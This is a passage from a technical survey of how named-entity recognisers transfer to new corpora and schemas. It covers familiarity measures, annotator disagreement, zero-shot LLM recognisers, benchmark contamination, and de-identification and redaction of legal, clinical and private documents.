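In a simpler experiment, Yang and colleagues prompted GPT-4, without any training, once with the original type names and once with the clearer ones. Its F1 rose from 51.8 to 57.8 with the clearer names, on the same text and gold mentions. Much newer models may depend less on the wording, but clear names take little effort to write.

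Even so, a shared list can't capture every dataset's labeling conventions. The best B2NER model reached only 72.1 on the English datasets, and many of its remaining errors were reasonable answers that broke a convention of the test set. For example, the gold labels in a collection of restaurant queries include the word "open" when they mark "open right now" as opening hours. The researchers doubt that written descriptions could convey such details, and consider such errors a limitation of the benchmarks.

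### Measuring how familiar the types are

A model may also do well on a "new" schema because its training data contained nearly the same types. Researchers call a test zero-shot if the model saw no examples of the types it must find during training. In *Familiarity*, Golde, Haller and colleagues (2024) show that many published tests hardly meet this definition. Some training sets labeled by language models contain more than 80% of the types in the usual test sets.

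They propose a measure of this overlap between type names, which differs from the overlap between names of people and places discussed earlier. To calculate the familiarity of a test type such as "musician":

1. Turn its name and the name of every training type into vectors, and compute the cosine similarity between them, with negative values set to zero.
2. Repeat each similarity once for every training mention of that type. A type with 50 mentions contributes 50 copies.
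3. Sort the copies from highest to lowest and keep the top 1,000, written $s_1, \dots, s_{1000}$.
4. Take a weighted average in which the copy at rank $k$ has weight $1/k$:

$$\text{Familiarity} = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{1000} s_k / k}{\sum_{k=1}^{1000} 1/k}$$

The weights strongly favour close matches. Suppose the training data has only ten mentions of "musician", with a similarity of 1, and the other 990 copies have a similarity of 0.6. The ten mentions then carry 39% of the weight, and the familiarity is 0.76.

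Golde and colleagues trained a separate version of GLiNER, a recogniser that can look for any entity type, on each of five large datasets, then tested every version on CrossNER and on queries about films and restaurants.

| Training set | Familiarity | Zero-shot F1 |
|---|---|---|
| NERetrieve | 0.563 | 28.7 |
| LitSet | 0.695 | 38.0 |
| PileNER | 0.887 | 56.8 |
| NuNER | 0.893 | 55.1 |
| AskNews | 0.899 | 58.5 |

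Poor labels could partly explain the low scores on the two least familiar sets. These are the only two that came from knowledge bases instead of language models, and LitSet has fewer than one labeled mention per sentence.

A better comparison uses selections from a single training set. GLiNER scored 45.8 when trained on NuNER types that closely resembled the test types, and 28.0 when trained on the least similar selection. The pattern was less regular for PileNER, where a selection with a familiarity of 0.389 gave a higher F1 than one with 0.551. Within each of the five full training sets, the correlation between a type's familiarity and its F1 was between 0.30 and 0.52, so familiarity explains at most about a quarter of the variation in F1 between types.

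The measure compares only the names of the types, a limitation that Golde and colleagues acknowledge. CoNLL-2003 has well over 1,000 training mentions of locations, so if a test corpus also has a type called "location", all 1,000 similarities equal 1, and so does the familiarity. Yet the tagger that Yang and colleagues trained on CoNLL-2003 had an F1 of 8.66 on OntoNotes locations. High familiarity is therefore a reason to doubt that a test was zero-shot, but it doesn't show that two corpora label text the same way.

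### Names that people label differently

All these remedies assume that each name has a correct label under a given schema. Mayhew, Blevins and colleagues (2023) found in *Universal NER* that this assumption often fails for organisations and locations. Their benchmark covers 13 languages and three entity types, and volunteers labelled most of it using shared guidelines with many examples.

The guidelines let the type depend on context. A restaurant is labelled a location when somebody goes there to eat and an organisation when it hires a chef. Similarly, a city is a location when people move there and an organisation when it levies taxes. CoNLL-2003 has similar cases, where city names stand for sports teams. But a short review that says only "we love pamelas" doesn't give enough context to tell whether the name means a location or an organisation.

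The researchers measured agreement as the F1 of one annotator's labels against the other's. These are the figures for their English web text, where two people labelled about a fifth of the documents:

| Part of the corpus | PER | LOC | ORG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 92.5 | 69.6 | 53.3 |
| Development | 94.9 | 78.6 | 64.0 |
| Test | 96.9 | 82.5 | 86.9 |

In the training part, a recogniser that copied one annotator perfectly would score 53.3 on organisations when scored against the other annotator's labels. Mayhew and colleagues found that confusion between ORG and LOC was especially common in the training and development parts, mainly in the reviews. On another English set, agreement was 100 for locations and 93.6 for organisations, though only 6% of it was labelled by two people. Disagreement therefore depends heavily on the kind of text, and a company processing customer reviews should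 expect more of it than a news agency.

Annotators settled some disagreements through discussion, agreeing on an interpretation and correcting their labels when they had only read the guidelines differently. Both versions remained when the disagreement was fundamental.

ACE's designers tried to avoid the choice. LDC's *EDT Guidelines V2 5 1* uses a single type, GPE, for a nation's territory, government and people. Annotators then add a role for each mention. *GPE Guidelines* (2005) gives France the role of an organisation when it signs a treaty, of a person when it "vacations in August", and of a location when leaders meet there. The main type stays the same across these mentions, but annotators still have to judge the role.

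In CleanCoNLL, Rücker and Akbik always label airports ORG, even in "the flight to Atlanta", where they admit that a reader might well see a location. Fixed rules like this make labels more consistent and easier for a recogniser to learn, but some labels look wrong to anyone who doesn't know the rule.

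## Large language models and recognisers that take any label

A tagger built on BERT can output only the entity types in its training corpus. Newer recognisers let users name the types they want when they run the model, so a law firm can ask for "treaty" or "court" without first labelling thousands of sentences. This ought to help them work on new kinds of text, because they aren't tied to one corpus's text or list of types. In results from 2025 and 2026, the best models do well on some text that a tagger trained on Reuters news would handle poorly, but they still score far below recognisers trained on the target corpus.

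### Three ways of working

The simplest way to recognise entities of any type is to prompt a general language model with the sentence, the list of types and perhaps some definitions or labelled examples.

Fine-tuning a language model to write out labelled text takes more work, because it needs labelled sentences, just as a BERT tagger does.

Open-type recognisers are mostly smaller models that their developers have already trained on a very wide range of types. The best known is GLiNER. Stepanov, Shtopko and colleagues (2026), in *The Million-Label NER*, explain how it matches spans of text to type names:

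1. Put the type names in front of the sentence, each after a special marker.
2. Run the whole string through one encoder, so that the types and the words can influence each other's vectors. The vector at each marker represents that type.
3. For every span up to a maximum length (twelve words in their own models), combine the vectors of its first and last words into one span vector.
4. Score every span $s$ against every type $c$ with a dot product, and squash the result to a value between 0 and 1:

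$$p(s, c) = \sigma(v_s \cdot e_c)$$

5. Drop the spans below a threshold. Accept the rest from the highest score down, skipping any that overlap a span already accepted.

To find bridges instead of cities, a user only has to change the word in step 1. But the encoder processes all the type names with every text, so long lists of types slow it down. Stepanov and colleagues encode the types separately and store the vectors, which makes their version up to 130 times as fast with 1,024 types.

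UniversalNER's developers instead had GPT-3.5 label passages from the Pile, a large text collection, and then trained a much smaller language model to reproduce the labels, prompting it for one entity type at a time. The labelled dataset, Pile-NER, has 45,889 samples, according to *ToMMeR* (Morand, Tomeh and colleagues, 2025), which also uses it. GLiNER was trained on Pile-NER too, so what both recognisers count as a name depends partly on GPT-3.5's labels.

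*Just Pass Twice* (Ewais, Hashish and Ali, 2026) turns a language model into a tagger. Such models read from left to right, so when the model reaches "Paris" in "Paris released a new album", it has not yet read "album". The method therefore feeds in the sentence twice and classifies the words of the second copy. Without the repetition, average F1 fell from 70.9 to 55.7. On CrossNER's politics sentences, the paper's smaller model took 90 seconds, compared with 33 for GLiNER and 1,970 for UniversalNER.

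### Fine-tuned models and output formats

Zhan and colleagues fine-tuned eight open language models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, using CoNLL-2003, OntoNotes, ACE 2005 and GENIA, a molecular biology corpus. In the last two, mentions can contain other mentions. The researchers also compared five ways of writing the answer. The table gives the average F1 of the eight models.

| Output format | CoNLL-2003 | OntoNotes | ACE 2005 | GENIA |
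|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence with bracketed names | 93.59 | 90.23 | 86.72 | 78.98 |
| Sentence with XML tags | 93.36 | 90.07 | 86.47 | 78.87 |
| Names grouped by type | 92.62 | 88.93 | 85.14 | 78.23 |
| Names with occurrence numbers | 93.25 | 89.10 | 82.30 | 77.85 |
| Names with character positions | 61.62 | 46.20 | 34.22 | 34.84 |

The models in the last row found the names but often gave the wrong positions. When Zhan and colleagues ignored the positions, the CoNLL-2003 average rose from 61.62 to 92.41. The models are bad at counting characters, and in the two that the team examined closely, 81% to 90% of the wrong positions were off by three characters or fewer. It is safer to have the model put brackets around the names and let an ordinary program work out the positions.

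With brackets, LLaMA3.1-8B scored 93.85 on CoNLL-2003 and 91.28 on OntoNotes. BERT-MRC, a strong encoder-based system, scored 93.04 and 91.11. On GENIA, the best language model scored 79.73, four points behind BERT-MRC. Zhan and colleagues attribute the gap to a lack of biomedical knowledge. But the other three specialised systems scored between 80.3 and 80.8, so most of the gap is due to BERT-MRC's unusually high score.

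None of these scores measures transfer, because the researchers fine-tuned each model on the training set of the corpus they tested it on. The scores show that a language model given enough labelled examples can learn the rules a group of annotators followed about as well as an encoder can.

The two kinds of system make different mistakes, though. These are the shares of each one's errors on CoNLL-2003:

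| Kind of error | BERT-MRC | LLaMA3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a name | 45.5% | 13.7% |
| Right boundaries, wrong type | 29.0% | 38.2% |
| Marked words with no gold label | 11.1% | 25.2% |
| Wrong boundaries | 14.4% | 22.9% |

Zhan and colleagues attribute the type errors to a conflict between what the model had already learned and what the guidelines require. For example, the gold label for "Permian" in "Permian cash prices" is MISC, but LLaMA labelled it a location, presumably because it had learned about the region. Some of the apparent errors may be mistakes in the gold data. LLaMA labelled "Super 12" MISC and the gold data leaves it unlabelled, but Super 12 was a rugby competition, and the annotators labelled other sports events MISC.

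### Scores without labelled examples

Zero-shot tests come closer to measuring transfer. The table combines results from Ewais and colleagues, Stepanov and colleagues, and Kim and Yoon's *DiZiNER* (2026). FabNER covers scientific literature on manufacturing, which is very unlike news. The last row shows results for a BERT tagger trained on each corpus, the second baseline used earlier for cross-corpus tests.

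| Recogniser | CoNLL-2003 | OntoNotes | GENIA | FabNER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 2023 | 52.5 | 29.7 | 41.6 | 15.3 |
| UniversalNER-7B | 72.2 | 27.8 | 54.1 | 24.8 |
| GLiNER | 64.6 | 32.2 | 55.5 | 23.6 |
| GLiNER with separate type encoder | 66.5 | 32.5 | 60.1 | 22.7 |
| Just Pass Twice, 4B | 78.1 | 43.1 | 50.8 | 27.8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 81.8 | 63.8 | 56.5 | 29.5 |
| DiZiNER | 86.9 | 62.5 | 60.1 | 29.5 |
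| BERT, trained on each corpus | 92.4 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.2 |

Progress since 2023 has been large on CoNLL-2003 and OntoNotes and smaller on FabNER. GPT-5 mini trails the trained BERT by 10.6 points on CoNLL-2003, 27.3 on OntoNotes and 34.7 on FabNER. It is a small model from August 2025, so the strongest current models may well do better.

Every zero-shot recogniser in the table does far worse on OntoNotes than on CoNLL-2003. The likely cause is OntoNotes' annotation rules, many of which nobody could guess from the type names. The text itself can't be much harder, because BERT scores about the same on both datasets once it has training labels.

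Kim and Yoon's DiZiNER is designed to work out such rules without gold labels by imitating the trial round in which human annotators compare their work and settle their guidelines. Eight open models label the same 25 passages from the training text. GPT-5 mini then examines where their labels differ and rewrites the instructions. The cycle repeats up to five times, at a total cost of about $40 per corpus.

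On CoNLL-2003, the system scored 5 points higher than GPT-5 mini alone. With the refined instructions, it correctly labelled "Cambridge" in a league table as an organisation. On OntoNotes, it scored slightly lower than GPT-5 mini alone. When the researchers used gold labels instead of the disagreements, the score rose by 5.6 points on OntoNotes and 10.5 on ACE 2005, but the average over all the corpora rose by only 0.3. Several models can agree about a phrase and still differ from the annotators.

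Newer commercial models clearly outperform GLiNER on at least one specialised kind of text. In *IntLawNER* (2026), a benchmark on international law, GPT-5.5 was given no examples and scored 87.8 on legal provisions, 81.6 on treaties and 60.6 on court cases. Although GLiNER accepts any label, it scored only 32.2, 6.5 and 2.3 on these types, worse than a set of hand-written search patterns.

Better-known models do not always score higher. On the German datasets of Brinner and colleagues, the models' average zero-shot F1 ranged from 43.0 to 50.7. Thesmall open model Gemma 4 12B scored highest, ahead of GPT-5.4 mini.

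Prompted scores also depend heavily on the set-up. The table lists ChatGPT at 52.5 on CoNLL-2003, while *DE-NER* (2026) reports 70.6 for GPT-3.5 with a plain prompt. On CrossNER's politics sentences, Ewais and colleagues measured 67.1 for GPT-5, but Kim and Yoon measured 72.8 for the smaller GPT-5 mini. Ewais and colleagues note that GPT results vary with the prompting strategy. A five-point difference between two papers is therefore weak evidence that one model is better.

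### Contamination

CoNLL-2003 has been online for more than twenty years, so a language model may have seen its test labels during training, a problem called contamination. Sainz, Campos and colleagues checked for this in *Did ChatGPT cheat on your test?* by asking ChatGPT to generate the first examples of each part of a dataset. It reproduced CoNLL-2003's first training example with the right labels. It also generated development and test examples, including annotation errors that skill at finding names would not produce, such as China labelled as a person.

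For ACE 2005, ChatGPT produced the right file format and plausible document names but invented the example. The team calls such a case "suspicious" and uses "contaminated" only for models that can reproduce real examples.

In a later paper, Sainz, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *NLP Evaluation in trouble*, distinguish three kinds of contamination. A model may have read the annotation guidelines, the raw text or the labels themselves. Test labels do the most harm and invalidate the experiment, in their view. Training labels leave comparisons with fine-tuned models intact but mean that a test is no longer zero-shot. They propose measuring the degree of contamination of a model $m$ by a dataset $d$ as

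$$C(m, d) = \frac{\text{examples that } m \text{ reproduces when given the } k \text{ examples before them}}{\text{all examples in } d}$$

A high value would be strong evidence of contamination, but a low one would not rule it out, because a model may have learned from examples that it can't recite. The researchers leave open whether such learning raises scores. Reciting a few opening lines also doesn't show that a model has learned the thousands of other sentences. *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task* (2024) describes a public database of evidence of contamination for many models and datasets.

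Zhan and colleagues tested whether the models relied on memorised pairs of names and labels. They replaced the labels PER, LOC, ORG and MISC with meaningless letters and fine-tuned the models on the result. If the models relied on memorised pairs, scores should have dropped. On average, scores changed by −0.17 points when the prompt explained the letters and by +0.01 when it didn't. The changes were just as small on CleanCoNLL, which is less likely to be online in full because users have to rebuild it with a script.

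This doesn't rule out contamination as firmly as Zhan and colleagues suggest. With 14,000 training sentences, a model can quickly learn that B means person, and then anything it remembers about the old labels is useful again. Their other test is more convincing. With only five labelled examples in the prompt, the same models scored far below their fine-tuned versions, which would be odd if they had memorised the answers.

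The zero-shot table also suggests that GPT-5 mini doesn't remember every gold label, since it scores 81.8 rather than 100. Differences in the annotation rules are a better explanation than contamination for most of the gap between CoNLL-2003 and OntoNotes scores. Contamination might contribute, since OntoNotes requires a licence and its labels may be less widespread online. But GLiNER also scores 32 points higher on CoNLL-2003, and it uses an encoder with under a billion parameters, which has much less capacity to memorise a test set.

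Contamination from annotation guidelines is harder to rule out. The CoNLL-2003 rules and many papers discussing them are public, so a model may correctly label "Italian" as MISC without having been trained on any test sentence. It would not have this advantage with an organisation's private rules for labelling contracts or case notes. For that reason alone, a zero-shot score on CoNLL-2003 probably overstates how well a model will follow an unfamiliar schema.

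### How much of the remaining gap is about rules

Some of this evidence suggests that general models have made the question of benchmark transfer obsolete. GPT-5.5 can label treaties without a training corpus, so there is little reason to ask how a tagger trained on Reuters news would perform on them. The opposing view is that the problem remains in a different form, because the user still has to define what counts as a name and the model has to guess whatever the instructions leave out.

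The scores by type in *DE-NER* support the second view. GPT-3.5 with a plain prompt reached an F1 of 91 on persons in CoNLL-2003, close to a trained tagger, but only 59 on organisations and 21 on MISC. "Person" means roughly the same thing to everyone, but the organisers of the 2003 competition decided for themselves what to count as MISC.

Morand and colleagues trained a small add-on that uses a language model's internal vectors to mark mentions of any type. With no training on the target corpora, it found 94.8% of the gold mentions in CoNLL-2003 and 73.0% in OntoNotes, but only 42.0% in ACE 2005, where annotators also mark pronouns and include words like "the" in mentions. It found 73.6% in FabNER, so most of the terms there are recognisable as names of something. The difficulty of assigning types to them is probably a large part of why zero-shot recognisers score below 30 on that corpus.

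Better evidence comes from changing the rules while keeping the test sentences the same. Ewais and colleagues trained one version of their model with only type names and another with written definitions, which raised the average F1 from 58.3 to 70.9. In restaurant queries, stating that "location" includes words like "nearby" raised the score for that type by 32.6 points. Few people would call "nearby" a name, so whoever writes that definition must already know how the annotators labelled such words.

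Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Reasoning Paradigm for Named Entity Recognition*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to reason about each name before labelling it. It averaged 74.7 over the five CrossNER fields, nine points above GLiNER. The same model averaged 78.9 on the versions of those test sets that Yang and colleagues had standardised, so cleaning up the labels raised its score by about four points.

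A handful of labelled examples doesn't always help. In *IntLawNER*, five examples raised GPT-5.5's score on United Nations-style resolutions from 87.5 to 95.1 but left its score on treaties almost unchanged. For chemical names, *Benchmarking GPT-5 for biomedical natural language processing* (2025) reports 88.6 without examples and 87.4 with five, against 95.0 for the best specialised system. In *Scaling Performance and Low-Resource Annotation with Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2026), the scores of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B generally kept rising as the prompt grew towards 500 labelled examples. A user who has labelled that many sentences has more than CrossNER provides for training, and could fine-tune a small model instead. Brinner and colleagues found that fine-tuning also narrowed the gap between exact and partial matches, which suggests that the models had learned where the annotators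 place boundaries.

So the second view fits the benchmark results better, though it doesn't explain everything. GPT-5.5 does much worse on court cases than on provisions under the same instructions, and this may be partly because the text itself is harder. The rules also matter more to some users than to others. A reporter searching leaked emails for company names can accept the model's default definition of a company, but a records office that must redact exactly what a regulation defines as personal information has to put that definition in the prompt and check whether the model follows it.

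## Results on legal, medical, historical and private documents

Few studies have tested recognisers on the documents that organisations need to process, such as company filings, patient notes and personnel records, but several of those studies report large drops in score. The F1 of a BERT tagger trained on CoNLL-2003 fell by 29 points on American company filings. A system that finds patients' details in medical notes scored about 10 points lower at another hospital. The drops vary widely between types of name, and how much they matter depends on what the output is used for.

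### Company filings and court papers

Au, Lampos and Cox (2022), in *E-NER*, tested CoNLL-trained recognisers directly on company filings. They labelled 52 documents filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission in 2010, such as quarterly reports and announcements to shareholders, containing 11,696 sentences and 8,821 names. They chose seven entity types with the help of a law firm, then merged them into CoNLL's four for the experiments, counting courts and governments as organisations and legislation as MISC.

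| Recogniser | News to news | News to filings | Filings to filings | Transfer loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup of training names | 59.6 | 13.6 | 49.1 | 35.5 |
| CRF, an older statistical tagger | 82.0 | 21.6 | 90.2 | 68.6 |
| BERT | 90.5 | 61.1 | 96.1 | 35.0 |

BERT's transfer loss is larger than its 29-point drop from the CoNLL score, because filings are easier than CoNLL text for a tagger trained on them. The paper's abstract describes the losses of 29.4 to 60.4 points as relative to training on filings, but they are drops from the CoNLL score. The 96.1 from training on filings may be too high. It comes from five-fold cross-validation, and the paper doesn't state whether the folds were split by filing or by sentence. If they were split by sentence, the same company's name could appear in both training and test text.

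Au and colleagues don't break down the errors, so the cause of the loss is uncertain. Length is a likely factor, since names in the filings average 2.7 words, against 1.4 in CoNLL-2003, and sentences are more than twice as long. Labelling rules may be another. One person labelled everything, after an attempt to use three crowd workers per document produced widely differing labels.

Names are also much rarer in the filings, at about 22 per 1,000 tokens compared with 116 in CoNLL-2003. This lowers precision even when the rate of false alarms is the same. A recogniser that found 95% of the names and wrongly marked five phrases per 1,000 tokens in both texts would have a precision of about 96% on CoNLL-2003 and 81% on the filings.

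Published legal corpora may underrepresent text with few names. *A Dataset of German Legal Documents for Named Entity Recognition* (2020) uses court decisions, because laws and regulations mention too few people, places and organisations for experiments. A ministry that ran a recogniser over its own regulations would probably get more false alarms per real name than the published scores suggest.

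The E-NER text is also tidier than a real filing because the team removed headers, page numbers and tables without sentences. In *Named Entity Recognition in the Legal Domain using a Pointer Generator Network*, Skylaki, Oskooei and colleagues (2020) used text extracted from PDFs of American court filings, typing and scanning errors included. Their training data listed the names in each document but not their positions, so they trained a network to write out the names instead of tagging words. It did better than the usual tagging networks on long documents.

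### Patient notes moved between hospitals

Hospitals usually have to remove identifying details from patient notes before researchers can use them. American privacy rules list 18 kinds of identifier. The software that finds them is a named-entity recogniser with types such as patient, doctor, date and phone number. The main systems described here were trained on clinical text, so these studies test a smaller change in the type of text than moving from Reuters news to hospital notes.

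In *A study of deep learning methods for de-identification of clinical notes*, Yang, Lyu and colleagues (2019) trained a recurrent network on the i2b2 2014 corpus of notes from Partners HealthCare in Boston and tested it on 200 notes from the University of Florida. Strict F1 fell from 95.5 to 85.7, and recall from 94.0% to 82.7%. Further training on 233 Florida notes, with added features such as lists of local names, raised F1 to 92.9. A model with the same features trained only on those 233 notes reached 92.0, so including the much larger Boston corpus improved F1 by only about a point.

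A newer model shows a similar loss in the other direction. Posada, Datta and colleagues (2026), in *SHIELD*, labelled 1,381 notes from Stanford as a test set. They trained an encoder on about 13,000 other Stanford notes, which the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash had labelled. Posada, Datta and Desai (2026), in *TIDE 2.0*, then compared its recall on the Stanford notes and on the 1,304 Boston notes:

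| Identifier | Stanford | Boston |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 94% | 85% |
| Doctors | 90% | 85% |
| Patients | 88% | 79% |
| ID numbers | 90% | 64% |
| Phone numbers | 85% | 56% |
| Hospitals | 79% | 39% |
| Locations | 55% | 65% |
| All | 88% | 77% |

Precision fell only from 89% to 87%, so the loss is easy to overlook. Someone who checks only what the system marked would find it about as accurate in Boston as at Stanford. They would discover the hospital names it missed only by reading the rest of the notes.

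Posada and colleagues suspect that hospital names, ID numbers and phone numbers follow local vocabulary and formats, though they did not examine the missed items. A result from an older Stanford model supports this explanation. The model found 87% of the hospital names in the Boston notes, and according to *TIDE 2.0*, its training data had included the Boston corpus. *SHIELD*, however, treats the 87% as a result on unfamiliar text.

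Some of the apparent loss comes from scoring. In *SHIELD*, every model scored near zero on ages in the Boston notes because the two corpora define an age differently. *TIDE 2.0* aligned the label boundaries, and its averages imply that the same kind of model found about 70% of those ages. Without that alignment, overall recall in Boston would have been 69% instead of 77%.

Both figures count an identifier as found if the system covers at least 80% of its characters and gives it the right type. If types are ignored and every character is counted separately, the system covered 99% of the identifying text at Stanford and 95% in Boston. Many of the identifiers counted as missed were therefore probably covered in part or given the wrong type. Blacking out what the system marked would still have hidden much of their text.

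Six general-purpose taggers for personal data did far worse, with recall between 18% and 48% on the Boston notes. They got credit for almost no doctors because they have a single type for people, while the corpus separates doctors from patients. With those two types merged, they found 40% to 82% of the names.

True recall may be lower than any of these figures, because identifiers that the annotators overlooked are not counted as misses. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026) reports that prompts written for a particular institution recover identifiers missing from both the systems' output and the gold labels. The Stanford labels could have such gaps because a language model marked the notes first and two people then reviewed its work. The reviewers may have been more likely to overlook identifiers that the model had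 missed.

### What a miss costs and what a false alarm costs

F1 gives equal weight to missed names and wrongly marked words, even when one error does far more harm than the other. If a recogniser misses a name in a redacted file, it may expose someone, and nobody can undo that once the file is public. A wrongly marked word in a search index only gives somebody one useless result.

A de-identification system with a high F1 can still leave many names exposed. *De-identification of child protection intake reports using relationship-based replacement (DI-REBAR)* describes a system for reports about children at risk. It had 99% precision and 92% recall on names, which gives an F1 of about 95. The test reports contained 7,464 names, so the system missed roughly 600.

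Two systems with nearly the same F1 can also have very different recall. The next table compares the hand-written rules in *TIDE 2.0*, tested on the Boston notes, with Privacy Filter, a small open model for marking personal data that OpenAI (2026) tested on made-up medical and legal questions. The last two rows are calculated from the precision and recall.

| | Hand-written rules | Privacy Filter |
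|---|---|---|
| Precision | 98% | 41.4% |
| Recall | 39% | 79.5% |
| F1 | 55.8 | 54.5 |
| Missed, per 1,000 to find | 610 | 205 |
| False alarms, per 1,000 to find | 8 | 1,125 |

The texts differ, and one test counts whole identifiers while the other counts tokens, so this is no contest between the two systems. It shows what F1 leaves out. To choose between two such results, a user can put a price on each kind of error:

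$$\text{Cost} = c_{\text{miss}} \cdot FN + c_{\text{false}} \cdot FP$$

With these numbers, the second result is less harmful overall if a miss does more than about 2.8 times as much harm as a false alarm. That ratio may well be lower for a search index, but it could be in the hundreds for a child protection file.

A common compromise is F2, which gives recall more weight:

$$F_2 = \frac{5PR}{4P + R}$$

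The rules then score 44 and Privacy Filter scores 67. OpenAI used F2, among other measures, to choose the model's settings, and users can adjust those settings to mark more or less text.

Marking every doubtful item for removal is also unsafe. Posada and colleagues cite a review by physicians in which most false alarms changed the clinical meaning of the note. *Not What the Doctor Ordered* (2025) suggests adding a second stage that checks whether each proposed removal is clinically relevant. It also says that its models, prompts and rules are unlikely to work at other hospitals without more tuning.

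Even perfect recall on names and numbers would not guarantee anonymity. *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text* points out that letters and reports routinely contain combinations of ordinary details that fit only one person.

### Redacting forms, emails and server logs

*REDACTIONBENCH* (Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) compared 35 entries, from small taggers to large language models, on a wider range of private documents. Its 200 documents include tax forms, prescriptions, leases, emails and server logs. About half are based on real documents and the rest are synthetic. Language models supplied much of the personal detail.

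Annotators marked some items as mandatory to redact, such as passwords, and others as contextual, meaning that reasonable people could leave them visible. The benchmark has its own measure, the R-Score, which is roughly

$$R = \frac{\text{mandatory items covered}}{\text{mandatory items} + \text{penalties}}$$

A model loses points for covering harmless text or only part of a contextual item, but normally loses none for leaving a contextual item uncovered. If a document has ten mandatory items and a model covers eight of them plus two harmless phrases, its R-Score is 8/12, or 0.67, while its F1 is 80. The best overall R-Score, 0.71, would correspond to an F1 of about 83 in this simple case, so R-Scores aren't directly comparable with F1 scores from other benchmarks.

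| Documents | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Privacy Filter | Best GLiNER | General GLiNER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Medical | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| Financial | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| Emails | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Server logs | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| All 11 categories | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.21 |

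The "Best GLiNER" column is for a version tuned for personal data, which scored more than twice as high as the general version. The scores in both GLiNER columns are slightly inflated because each model's threshold was chosen by its performance on the benchmark itself. All but two categories have 16 to 18 documents (the others have 15 and 36), so small differences within a row mean little.

Privacy Filter did about as well as the large commercial models on legal and medical documents, and it can run on a laptop. Running locally matters to hospitals because many restrict sending patient notes to an outside service. It did badly on server logs, where even the best model scored only 0.44.

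Brynjólfsson and colleagues also asked 85 people to redact excerpts. On the 48 documents used to compare them with the models, the participants' majority decisions scored 0.77, while GPT-5.4 scored 0.81. But the participants were not experts, and nobody had told them which items were mandatory. They redacted 89% of the mandatory items and 48% of the contextual ones. Some redacted almost every contextual item and others hardly any, so an organisation can't leave that choice to individual redactors.

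The R-Score penalises misses and false alarms almost equally, which is odd for a measure of redaction. A model that misses two of ten mandatory items and makes no other mistake scores 0.80, while one that redacts all ten plus two harmless phrases scores 0.83. An organisation worried about exposure therefore needs the recall figure as well.

Privacy Filter's results show how much scores can change with the labelling rules. OpenAI reports a per-token F1 of 96.0 on a large synthetic benchmark, compared with the 54.5 on the medical and legal questions. Those questions have labels only for the details of the person asking, so marking anybody else's name counts as a false alarm. Fine-tuning on 1% of that dataset's training examples raised F1 to 87.9, and using 10% raised it to 96.2, so a modest number of labelled examples was evidently enough to close most of the gap.

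Privacy Filter also depends heavily on the surrounding words. In another of OpenAI's tests, it found 92% of phone numbers when a phrase before the number identified it as one, 57% when the phrase came afterwards, and 32% when there was no such phrase. It could therefore be much more likely to miss bare numbers in a spreadsheet column than the same numbers in a letter.

The emails in the benchmark are all synthetic. Brynjólfsson and colleagues considered well-known public collections, including emails from the energy company Enron, but found them mostly short and seldom sensitive. The email scores are therefore at best a rough guide for a business that wants to redact real customer messages.

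### Novels and old newspapers

Fiction differs from the benchmarks mainly in what counts as a name. *Annotation Guidelines for Corpus Novelties* (Amalvy and Labatut, 2024) gives rules for labelling novels so that software can map which characters appear together. Its character type includes animals, robots and magical creatures. It also covers some descriptions, because an important character may have no proper name.

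In Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, "Director of Hatcheries and Conditioning" counts as a single mention of a character. CoNLL-2003 doesn't label job titles, so a recogniser trained on it would probably mark only the institution, if anything. "Lannisters", a family in George R. R. Martin's novels, has a separate label for groups, although most corpora would label it as a person.

Whether to label a description can depend on how often it refers to the same character. An annotator who has read the whole book can judge that, but a tagger that receives one sentence at a time lacks the information, however good its encoder is. Authors also misspell names on purpose. In *The Blade Itself*, a character with a speech impediment says "Theverar" for Severard, and the guidelines treat it as a normal mention.

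Some errors matter more than others here too. Missing the nickname that everyone uses for a novel's hero could remove most of the hero's connections from a map of the characters, while missing a name that occurs once barely changes the map.

Old newspapers are difficult because they combine scanning errors, old spellings and forgotten names. The HIPE competitions of 2020 and 2022 tested recognisers on digitised newspapers, some about two centuries old.

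### Where transfer went well

Some recognisers did well on new documents. In *Improving the Performance of Radiology Report De-identification with Large-Scale Training* (2025), a model trained on a large and varied set of Stanford reports largely matched the high scores of an earlier model on reports from Penn, across every type of identifier. In *Automatic de-identification of French electronic health records*, models trained only on discharge summaries also did well on emergency-room passes and appointment notices.

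Both cases involve a small shift in the type of text, the first within radiology reports and the second within French hospital paperwork. Larger shifts went well when the developers added some local labels, as at the University of Florida. In *De-identification of clinical notes with pseudo-labeling using regular expression rules*, a Korean model built on radiology reports improved significantly on other notes after a small number of them were added to its training data. Entity types that look similar everywhere also carry over better. Posada and colleagues' model kept most of its recall on dates and people's names, although its recall on hospitals halved.

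None of these successes involved a recogniser trained on CoNLL-2003 or OntoNotes. They suggest that one hospital's recogniser can work well at another, but they don't show that a recogniser trained on news would do as well.

It is hard to say how typical these results are. Much of the medical evidence comes from a few large university hospitals, and *Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification* (Kuo, Soltan and colleagues, 2025) evaluated models at a single centre in Oxford. Outsiders often can't check the results because the notes are private. For example, one of the Stanford training sets, with 46,313 radiology reports, is not publicly available. When researchers do release notes, they first replace the real identifiers with invented ones, which may be easier or harder to find than the real ones.

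Published results probably also over-represent failures. A company whose downloaded recogniser works on its contracts has little reason to write a paper about it. Au and colleagues ran their experiments to verify the need for a legal corpus, and a small drop in scores would have weakened their case for the one they had built. Teams that release their own tool have the opposite incentive, to show that it works well.

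## Testing a recogniser on your own text

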